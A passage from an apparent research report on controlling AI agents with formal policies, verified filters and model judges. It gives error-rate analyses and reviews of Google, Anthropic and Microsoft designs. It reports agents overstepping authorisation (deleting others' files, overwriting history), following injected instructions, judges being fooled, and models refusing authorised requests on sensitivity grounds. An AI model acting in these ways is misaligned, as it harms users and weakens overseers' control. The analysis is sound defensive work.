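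Someone also has to decide how broad the requirement R should be. Jackson and Zave ask whether the zoo's requirement is about the turnstile or about the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers might recommend selling the land. Similarly, "no theft" is narrower than "no payment that leaves Alice worse off", and checking the broader requirement would require knowledge of her finances and plans.

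By the same analysis, the failure at PocketOS came from a false domain assumption, that whoever holds a valid token is acting on the customer's wishes. Railway's rule that only the holder of a valid token may delete a volume protects customers only if that assumption is true.

### How much of the work is specification?

Engineers who verify aircraft and spacecraft software have long faced this problem. Rozier argues in *Specification*, a paper based on a 2016 talk, that specification is the biggest bottleneck in formal methods. In one study of an automated air traffic control system, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for a verification tool that then ran for less than 10 hours. In a follow-up study, they spent over 1,000 hours preparing inputs for 1,620 checks, which ran for about five minutes each, or 135 hours in total.

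These figures overstate the case a little. The inputs included a model of the system as well as the specification, and an hour of computing is much cheaper than an hour of an engineer's time. But Rozier points out that software can increasingly generate the system model from the specification, while no comparable software generates the specification itself. Some NASA requirements documents mix descriptions of the system, rules for its behaviour and legal justifications, sometimes in one sentence.

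*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the software verification company Galois, goes further than Rozier and argues that for most systems, nobody could currently write a precise and coherent specification. Verifying a widely used compiler would be very expensive, but engineers know how to do it because it is clear what a compiler should do. It isn't clear what a web browser should do, or even what counts as a PDF file. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format. Many real files deviate from the published standard, and each PDF reader repairs them in its own way, so the engineers couldn't tell whether most files in a large collection were good or bad. Their final specification described neither how existing readers behave nor how they should behave.

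Clients often can't help either. When Galois asks a client whether a specification should allow some behaviour, the client typically hasn't thought about it. An airline would probably be in the same position if it had to say whether "just reply 'compensation'" counts as offering compensation.

A filter doesn't need a complete specification, though. Galois gives the example of the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that ordinary programs won't cause memory errors. This rule is simple and useful, and it applies even to programs whose full purpose nobody has written down. "Pay only accounts that Alice has confirmed" is a similar partial specification, and it doesn't require a theory of what a good assistant does. Missing specifications are therefore a strong objection to a filter for all harm, but a much weaker one to a filter for unauthorised payments.

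### Where bugs remain after a proof

If verification only moved the difficulty elsewhere, verified systems should have about as many faults as others, but in different places. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for those places. They spent more than eight months examining three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs:

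| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected a single read to return a client's whole request, and crashed when it returned part of one |
| verification tools | 3 | after a crash in the prover, IronFleet's tool could accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood |
| specifications and test conditions | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once |
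| verified protocols | 0 | – |

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the 11 bugs in the first row are false domain assumptions. The code was verified on the assumption that the network and disk would behave in a certain way, and they didn't. One of these bugs resembles prompt injection. A Verdi client could put a line break and a second command inside a data item's name, and the server would execute the second command.

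IronFleet discarded duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. A payment system with the same gap in its specification could pass verification and charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and replied that their promised guarantee didn't cover this feature, so the two groups disagreed about what the specification should have required.

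The study only partly supports the sceptic. Protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement, yet Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in these three verified systems, though they found many in records of unverified ones. The bugs they did find in the verified systems were concentrated in interface components, which typically amounted to a few hundred lines of code, and their testing toolkit could detect 13 of the 16. They also suggest deliberately adding bugs to a program to check whether it still satisfies its specification. A bank could similarly add a theft to a list of permitted actions and check whether its rules reject it.

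Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and specifications of harm would probably contain more errors than the few found here. The three systems implement published protocols, and experts largely agree on how those protocols should behave, but there is no similar agreement about which emails are inappropriate.

### Proof-carrying code

A system can also shift much of the work of verification from the filter to whoever supplies the program. George Necula and Peter Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced proof-carrying code. An operating system publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run a program inside the system must attach a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The proof can be hard to find but is easy to check. Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select incoming network data. Checking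 a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the program then needed no further checks while it ran.

This offers a way round part of the problem with run_python. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that can correctly classify every script unaided, but a proof checker only has to confirm that each step of a supplied proof is valid. The agent would write both the script and the proof, and a correct checker would reject a false proof even from a hijacked agent. Harmless scripts would still not run if the agent found no proof for them. AI models have become much better at formal proofs, so writing them is less of a burden for the agent than it was for programmers in 1996.

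Necula and Lee's method makes it easy to check that a stranger's program follows a policy, but someone still has to write the policy, and the method doesn't make that easier. Their policy for packet filters let a filter read only the packet and a small working area of memory and write only to that area, and it forbade loops. A filter that discarded every email to Alice would obey this policy and could carry a valid proof.

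### When does a policy match its text?

Companies usually begin with a policy in English, so one test of a formal policy is whether it matches the text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion called mutual entailment, which requires the text and the formal policy to agree on what to authorise in every state the system can reach. AWS's refund rule fails this test only for refunds of exactly $500, which the text permits but the formal policy forbids.

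Numbers make such differences easy to find. With a phrase like "do not share sensitive data", the text doesn't settle every case, so any automatic procedure that compares it with code can only give a probable answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore breaks the task into three open problems:

- Grounding means fixing a vocabulary for the comparison. Someone has to define which data is sensitive, which websites are trusted and which actions exist before the question of agreement has a clear meaning.
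- Checkability is the problem of comparing the text and the policy reliably even with that vocabulary in place. Restricting both to simple, standard forms might help.
- Synthesis means translating the text into a policy with a known limit on how far the two can still disagree, and updating the policy as the task develops.

Current translators are far from such a limit, since more than a third of the candidate airline rules in the *NOMOS* tests could not work as written. Even a small limit might not be enough. A policy that agrees with its text in 99.9 per cent of states might be good enough if errors occurred at random, but an attacker would look for the other 0.1 per cent.

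Mutual entailment also compares the policy only with the text. If a hospital's written rules don't mention text messages, a faithful policy will let an agent send a diagnosis by text message. In terms of the earlier formula, the criterion helps an author get from a written requirement to a specification, but it can't show that the requirement is adequate or that the assumptions behind it are true.

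### Deciding before the event

So far the evidence supports the sceptic on one point, that someone still has to decide what the policy should forbid. But when and where they decide matters. Legal scholars have long studied this question, because lawmakers also choose between settling matters in advance and leaving them to a judge.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses the choice between the two in economic terms. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard. Kaplow distinguishes them by whether the law's content is determined before or after people act. Either way, someone has to work out what speed is excessive. The legislature does this once for a rule, whereas a standard leaves drivers to guess and a court to work it out in each case that comes before it. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work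 to apply, so rules become more attractive the more often a situation arises.

Suppose an airline spends 40 hours writing, testing and reviewing a refund rule, and an employee would otherwise spend four minutes judging each refund. After 600 refunds, the rule has saved as much time as it took to produce. For a situation that occurs once in ten years, most of those 40 hours would be wasted, and the airline would do better to let a person decide.

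With agents, the time each decision takes matters less, because a model judge needs only a second or so. The main advantages of deciding early are that a rule's author can take days over it, show it to colleagues, and finish before any attacker's text arrives, as Conseca's isolated policy generator does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that repairs to explicit policies accumulate. If engineers only narrow the set of permitted actions, everything the policy blocked before stays blocked. Retraining a model judge to recognise a new kind of theft doesn't guarantee that it will still recognise the old kinds.

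Reusing a rule also has drawbacks. A bank that uses one rule for a million customers needs to review it only once, but a mistake in the rule affects all of them. The rule's assumptions must also hold everywhere it is used. For example, requiring a customer's confirmation works in an app that only the customer can operate, but fails wherever the agent can press the confirmation button.

One limit of the legal comparison is that a court applies a standard after the act, when it knows what happened and can order compensation, while a filter has to decide beforehand. Replacing the filter's rules with a model judge makes the test as vague as a legal standard, but the decision still comes before the consequences are known. Audits and refunds are closer to what courts do because they happen after the act.

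### No vehicles in the park

Deciding in advance works less well for cases that nobody foresaw. In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart says that such rules have an open texture. They have a core of clear cases and an uncertain fringe where someone must make a choice.

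Hart gives two reasons for this. Lawmakers don't know every combination of facts that may arise, so they haven't fully decided what they want. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, someone has to weigh the quiet of the park against the child's pleasure. The lawmakers never compared the two, so their intention can't settle the question. This fits what Galois hears from its clients. Better interviews would help if someone already had the specification in mind, but in many cases nobody decides what the answer should be until they have to.

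The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart that same year, arguing that even clear words depend on purpose. In his example, a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the rule against vehicles was meant to exclude it. A filter can have the same problem even when its terms are very precise. "Never delete a production volume without approval" is probably the right rule for a coding agent. But if a fault exposes that volume to the public at night, when nobody is awake to give approval, blocking the deletion may do more harm than allowing it.

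Code handles open texture worse than a park keeper does, because it returns a definite answer even in uncertain cases. If a programmer defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the program bans electric wheelchairs and admits horse-drawn carriages, even though nobody chose those results.

An allowlist that sends every unlisted action to a person avoids some of these accidents, but not those in which a listed action happens in unusual circumstances.

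### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to formalise much more than payments and deletions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees, such as a proof that the chance of a certain harm stays below some limit. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Each guarantee needs three components:

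- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound that others can check.

In this proposal, the world model does the job of W, and the safety specification can refer to outcomes in the world, so it is closer to a requirement than to a filter's rules about tool calls. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a formal specification could forbid harm, and they cite the definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues as a candidate.

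They don't claim that such a specification would be easy to produce. They rank approaches from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. Natural-language rules interpreted by a model are at level 2. Hand-written formal rules for limited properties are at level 3, where most filters for agents belong. Level 4 rules are also formal but rely on neural networks to recognise concepts such as "person" or "injury". Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety come only at level 6.

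The paper illustrates the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on a huge number of facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice the chatbot believes is harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, so people would disagree about borderline cases even if they knew all the facts.

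The guarantee also weakens as the world model becomes less certain. Suppose engineers have proved that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues then put the probability of safe behaviour at

```
at least (1 − ε)^n
```

If each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the chance of finishing without an error is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. An agent that works for days would need an extremely accurate model.

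#### Critics

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. For threats that involve human biology, nobody has a detailed enough model or could measure all the inputs it would need. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells.

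Their main reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That inference seems weaker, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every route. Also, people can't necessarily read and audit a model inside a neural network.

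People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest leaving human behaviour unspecified, so that the verifier must prove safety for every behaviour in a given set. For Alice's bank, that could mean proving that no theft occurs whatever she clicks. The proof wouldn't assume that she reads the confirmation screen, but a system that meets this condition might have to refuse many payments she wants.

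#### The programme since 2024

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024, initially led by Dalrymple, and aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should work only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had abandoned plans to train specialised AI for the project, because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

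The current programme director, Nora Ammann, set out the new direction in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that the £18 million intended for that training went instead to software tools for large-scale modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

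Formal specifications of harm remain part of the research. Ammann mentions one form, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, which is close to Richens and colleagues' formula. But the programme's first applications are in software, where engineers can often say precisely what should happen.

Ammann also says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to examine these carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that help people state their goals and that search for surprising cases a specification allows. It also funds research on how the people a system affects should settle disagreements over acceptable risk, which a proof can't settle. Galois expects the same shift, and adds that even an AI model like Claude can't tell people what to want.

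### What moves, what shrinks and what remains

Filtering does move the interpretation of words like "sensitive" and "harmful" to the people and models that write the policy. But this makes the problem smaller for common, well-understood actions, because one careful decision replaces thousands of hurried ones, attackers have less opportunity to influence it, and software can prove that the filter follows it. The benefit is largest for payments, deletions and access to named files, where even a partial specification prevents serious harm.

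Moving the difficulty into the specification helps much less when harm depends on what a text means or on circumstances nobody foresaw. Even a perfect enforcement engine doesn't help a policy author who can't say in advance which summaries are misleading, and a policy that leaves such cases out gives no protection against them.

Developers also need to recheck the assumptions after the policy is finished. Suppose the bank's developers prove that the filter controls send_money correctly, then six months later give Alice's assistant a second tool, schedule_payment. The proof is still valid, and the policy still matches its authors' intent, but the agent can now move money without calling send_money. The filter won't prevent theft through schedule_payment until someone notices and extends the rule.

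## Can a model judge what the rules cannot express?

A fixed rule can make sure Alice's assistant emails only her accountant, but it can't determine whether the income figure in the email is right. A model judge might, because it can compare the email with her bank records and flag a missing digit. It can also compare a proposed payment with what she asked for.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compares rules with model judges. Yang distinguishes lexical threats, which contain a telltale string such as a command to erase a whole disk, from semantic threats, which look like harmless actions. The same network command, for example, can send routine usage statistics or stolen files. Yang wrote extra rules for cloud services and tested them on actions not used to write them. Overall accuracy rose from 48 to 56 per cent, but it didn't change in the three categories made up of semantic threats. Four model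 judges scored about 84 to 85 per cent on the same actions. Most of the attacks in this test were semantic, which favours the judges.

On another 630 actions, where the rules already did well, adding a judge cut misses from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent and left false alarms at 2.1 per cent. The judge could overrule the rules only when it was confident. In an earlier version without this condition, the judge increased false alarms from 2.3 to 9.0 per cent.

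A judge can also use evidence of a command's consequences. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approver that reads a report of what a command did in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. In one case, the user asked a coding agent to deploy a project by running a tool that also overwrote the project's source code. Claude Code's automatic approval let the command run because it was exactly what the user had requested. The sandbox report showed that a comment had replaced the source code, which was enough to justify blocking the command. A fixed rule could use the same report, but only if someone had foreseen that a deployment tool might destroy source code.

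A company that uses a model as the judge gives up fixed verdicts that it can prove things about. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's checker, given the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. The text a judge reads can also mislead it.

### The price of fewer misses

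Many judges give each action a risk score, and the filter blocks every action above some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Suppose a judge rates payments from Alice's account as high, medium or low risk, with these results:

| Rating | Share of thefts | Share of legitimate payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| medium | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
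| low | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

A filter that blocks only high-risk payments misses 40 per cent of thefts and blocks 2 per cent of legitimate payments. If it also blocks medium-risk payments, those figures become 10 per cent and 20 per cent. To miss only 5 per cent of thefts, it has to block a random half of the low-risk payments too, and it then blocks 60 per cent of legitimate payments.

No other rule based on these ratings does better. Blocking payments with a high ratio catches the most thefts for each legitimate payment blocked, so the filter should block those first and move down the table only when it has to catch more. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and Ray used it to prove a limit for all filters with the same information. The limit, which Ray calls the frontier, is the lowest possible rate of false blocks for each rate of misses.

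The example also shows why a single pair of error rates is a poor way to compare judges. The same judge might miss 40 per cent of harmful actions and block 2 per cent of harmless ones at one threshold, but miss 10 per cent and block 20 per cent at another. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises companies to set the threshold according to how many false blocks they can accept, instead of keeping the judge's default.

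### Ten steps

Agents make many calls, so small error rates add up. Suppose a judge misses 5 per cent of violations and a hijacked agent proposes ten calls, all of them violations. The chance that the judge misses at least one is

```
1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40
```

For an ordinary agent, each call might have only a 10 per cent chance of being a violation. The chance that a given call is a violation and the judge misses it is then 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005, and over ten calls the chance of at least one miss is

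```
1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 ≈ 0.05
```

Over 100 such calls, it rises to 39 per cent.

To keep the hijacked agent's chance of success over ten calls at 5 per cent, the judge could miss only about 0.5 per cent of violations. With the ratings in the table, a judge that strict would block 96 per cent of legitimate payments.

These formulas, which come from Ray's paper, assume that a miss on one call doesn't change the chance of a miss on the next. But real errors are often correlated. If the agent proposes the same violation ten times and the judge gives the same verdict every time, the chance of a miss is 5 per cent, not the 40 per cent the formulas give. However the errors are correlated, the chance of at least one miss in ten calls can't exceed 50 per cent, the sum of the ten 5 per cent chances. The formulas also assume that blocking one call doesn't affect what the agent proposes next, but it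 often does.

### A test of 23 judges

Ray measured how well real judges separate violations from permitted actions. Each of 23 judges, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.5, rated the risk of 132 instructions from AgentDojo. Of these instructions, 97 were users' requests and 35 were attackers' goals.

The usual summary of such ratings is the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen compliant item, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 23 judges had AUCs from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models weren't consistently better. Averaging the scores of three judges gave an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best of the three. Combining judges can therefore bring performance closer to the frontier for the text they all read, but not past it.

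Ray then used half of the items to set each threshold, aiming to keep the miss rate below a target, and the other half to test it. With a target of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything. This reflects the small number of violations more than the quality of the judges. Each half contained only 17 or 18 violations, and the method needs at least 19 to guarantee a 5 per cent miss rate without blocking everything.

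With a target of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024, missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of compliant items. With so few examples, the method sets the threshold at the lowest score of any violation in the first half, so one violation that looks innocent is enough to make the filter block most items.

The judges read only the instructions, not full tool calls with their history, so some attacks were bound to look innocent. For example, one attacker's goal in AgentDojo is to have the agent visit a certain web page, which many users might also request. On a separate set of 60 full tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.98 and blocked only 3 per cent of compliant calls at the 10 per cent target. Most of the 23 judges were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current models can probably do better than the judges did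 in this test.

### Telling the judge where the line is

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested newer judges on full tool calls. Most were decision models, which were introduced in September 2026 and return a probability for each yes-or-no question without writing text. The judges checked 2,643 synthetic calls against rules such as "permanently deletes data". Some harmless calls, such as moving a file to the trash or saving a note that quotes a deletion command, closely resembled violations.

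With a one-sentence definition of each rule, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3 per cent of violations in the final test but interrupted 30.6 per cent of harmless actions. Interruptions were frequent partly because each action had to pass 23 rules, any of which could raise a false alarm. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to each definition, detection rose to 98.2 per cent and interruptions fell to 4.8 per cent. The median answer took 0.12 seconds.

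Both kinds of error can fall together because the longer rules give the judge new information. "Permanently deletes data" doesn't specify whether moving data to the trash counts, so a judge with only the definition has to guess. The improvement wasn't limited to the original scenarios, since Jev's detection rate also rose from 84.6 to 95.6 per cent on 16 kinds of task written later. However, Beno works for a company that builds such a filter. The study also doesn't establish how the judges would perform against a deliberate attacker.

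The study by Yang and colleagues shows that an automatic approval system can wrongly approve an action when nobody has stated the limits. They examined the systems of three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the approval system allowed it.

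The researchers then added one sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, owner and, in most cases, software component. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
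| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a better judge couldn't have known about it. Stronger models didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker for Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. This happened only because the model refused to answer in the check's detailed second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. False blocks in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

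The benchmark's requests are deliberately vague, so these miss rates don't describe everyday use. But they suggest that a judge is poor at deciding what an agent may do when nobody has set the limits. Once someone decides that the agent may delete only Alex's files in the test environment, a program could enforce that limit without a judge by checking each file's location and owner.

Models also often misjudge authorisation when they have the relevant facts. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models from spring 2026 as agents that had to decide for themselves whether to act. Like Ray's experiment with swapped sources, the benchmark uses pairs of cases that differ in one fact. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague, and the memo's author is either a verified member of staff or an unverified outsider. The models handled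 both cases correctly in 5.8 per cent of pairs without that fact, and in 49 per cent when they were given source labels and a list of the user's permissions. Most of the remaining failures were on authorised requests, 37 per cent of which the models failed to carry out. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the data was sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it.

### Google: a judge beside the access rules

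Companies that build agents disagree about whether a model should make the final decision. In November 2026, Google was offering a preview of semantic governance policies, which put a language model between an agent and its tools. According to Google Cloud, the model checks each proposed call against the user's request and against company rules written in plain English, and the call has to pass both checks.

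*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a finance department's agent under a company rule that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When the agent tries to follow a hidden instruction in a document to delete draft forecasts, the judge stops it because the user never asked for a deletion.

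Google uses a model mainly because people's requests are too varied for static permissions. Permission to use the email tool, for example, doesn't ensure that a particular email matches what the user wanted. Using a model also lets legal and compliance staff write and change the rules without waiting for a programmer. However, some of Google's examples don't need a model. One rule accepts refund requests only up to $80, and a comparison in code would apply that limit the same way every time.

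Google presents the judge as an addition to fixed controls. The ordinary access rules stay in force, and the judge can't override them. A Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run in which the system records them without enforcing them.

### Anthropic: a judge in place of the user

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users had been approving 93 per cent of permission requests and tended to stop reading them. Some switched the requests off. In auto mode, fixed rules allow safe actions such as reading files, and a model judges riskier ones, such as most shell commands.

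The judge works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case and may clear it. Anthropic published the error rates for both:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

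The second stage removes nearly all false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. "Overeager" means that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

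The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor an outsider's text could influence the verdict, and tests on overeager actions showed that including them made the judge worse. Without tool results, however, the judge may lack facts it needs. If the agent cancels a job by its ID number, for example, the job's owner may appear only in an earlier tool result. For such cancellations, Yang and colleagues found that judges with clearly stated limits missed 60 per cent of violations without the tool results and 4 per cent with them.

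By August 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 per cent. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the experiment supports Anthropic's central argument that auto mode should be compared with how people actually behave, not with a perfect reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

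The results of Yang and colleagues were far worse than the 89 per cent, probably because the actions were different. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were obviously dangerous, while most of the unauthorised actions in the other study were wrong only because they broke limits that nobody had stated.

### Microsoft: no model in the decision

Microsoft took the opposite position for its agent governance toolkit. Its *ADR 0004* (2026), a record of a design decision from March, keeps language models out of the decision to allow or block an action. That decision depends only on rules in code, including Cedar rules.

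Engineers can test a deterministic policy and explain its decisions afterwards, and it takes little enough compute to run before every action. It also keeps working when a model service is slow or unavailable. A filter that depends on such a service must either stop all work or let actions through unchecked when the service fails.

Microsoft accepts that this design can't judge the meaning of open-ended text at the moment of decision. People make those judgments beforehand, when they draft the policies, or afterwards, when they review what a policy would have blocked in a trial run. This suits a company whose rules concern amounts, roles and named tools, but it doesn't help with a misleading email to an approved recipient, which passes every rule and may do harm before anyone reviews it.

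### Judges that can only say no

A filter can use a judge without letting it approve actions that the fixed rules forbid. In this design, an action runs only if the rules permit it and the judge also approves, so the judge can only add restrictions.

Tiffany and colleagues use judges this way in Sapien, where a policy can include a yes-or-no question for a model. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise notes.md and email the summary to a colleague. The fixed part of the policy lets the agent read the file and then send one email to the colleague's address. The judge receives only the text of the file and the email, and answers only whether the email faithfully summarises the file.

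| Proposed email | Fixed rules | Verdict if the judge works | Verdict if the judge is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate summary to the colleague | permit | allow | allow |
| misleading summary to the colleague | permit | block | allow |
| anything to a stranger | forbid | block | block |
| a second email to the colleague | forbid | block | block |

If an attacker gets the judge to approve everything, the filter is exactly as permissive as the fixed rules alone. The colleague might receive a misleading summary, but the notes can't go to a stranger. Sapien's published security figures are for the case where every judge has been fooled, so a working judge can only improve on them.

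The judge also has less to get wrong with a single narrow question than with a general question about whether an action is safe. Sapien's policies use such questions only about 0.6 times per task on AgentDojo and once per task on the longer Toolathlon tasks.

Adding a model judge after the fixed rules can catch many more violations while blocking few additional legitimate actions. Suppose the rules miss 20 per cent of violations and block 5 per cent of legitimate actions, and the judge misses 17 per cent of the violations that reach it and blocks 0.4 per cent of the legitimate actions. Together they miss 3.4 per cent of violations (0.20 × 0.17) and block about 5.4 per cent of legitimate actions. This improvement is possible because the judge reads text that the rules ignore.

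But each added check can only increase false blocks. In one of Sapien's tests, a judge rejected a legitimate change to a user's rent payment because the user had called it a "standing order" and the bank's records listed it as a single payment. An attacker who can't get a forbidden action approved may still be able to make the judge reject useful work.

The design would lose its guarantee if a model could grant exceptions to the rules. Suppose a bank's rules forbid payments to new accounts unless a model finds the invoice convincing. Anyone who fools the model can then get paid, so the filter is only as reliable as the model for payments to new accounts. The bank could keep the guarantee by having the customer confirm each new account and using the model only to reject suspicious invoices.

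The guarantee is more useful when the fixed rules permit fewer actions. In the summary task, they are strict enough that a fooled judge can misjudge only the wording of one email. A coding agent needs a shell that can run almost any command, so its fixed rules must permit far more. If its judge is fooled, little else may stop the agent from deleting a database.

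## What does an agent do after a filter blocks it?

When a filter blocks a call, the run usually continues. The agent receives a message in place of the tool's result, and it may then correct its mistake, repeat the same call, give up, or try to get the same result with another tool. Error rates for single calls don't show which of these will happen, so a filter that does well on a list of calls may do better or worse when an agent can respond to its blocks.

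### Blocking a mistake can save the task

Filters do best when the agent is trying to follow the rules but gets them wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench. The airline's tools accept any well-formed call, so if the agent asks to cancel a ticket against the policy, the tool cancels it and reports success. In 78 per cent of the observed failures, the database was wrong at the end but no tool had reported an error.

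Four hand-written checks screen the agent's tool calls. One permits a cancellation only if the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already taken allow it. The others stop changes to the number of passengers, incorrect baggage updates, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. Each check reads the database and either allows the call or returns a reason for refusing it.

With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the agent completed 29.6 per cent of 250 runs without the checks and 42.0 per cent with them. A repeat with 750 runs in each condition gave nearly the same result, 30.8 and 43.1 per cent. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. Hong and colleagues' checks also raised task success on this benchmark.

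Blocking a forbidden change to the database can raise the success rate, because such a change usually ruins the task, while a block leaves the database as it was and lets the agent try again. On the 26 tasks where the checks blocked something, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, which could be chance.

The checks also helped in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the cancellation check relies on the database rather than the customer's account.

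A newer model still made such mistakes. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers ran this test only once, so the true gain could be close to zero.

### When the checks didn't help

Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They also removed checks one at a time from a set of five. That set included a rule on basic economy tickets, which they left out of the final four.

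| Check | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | False blocks | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 |
| basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 |

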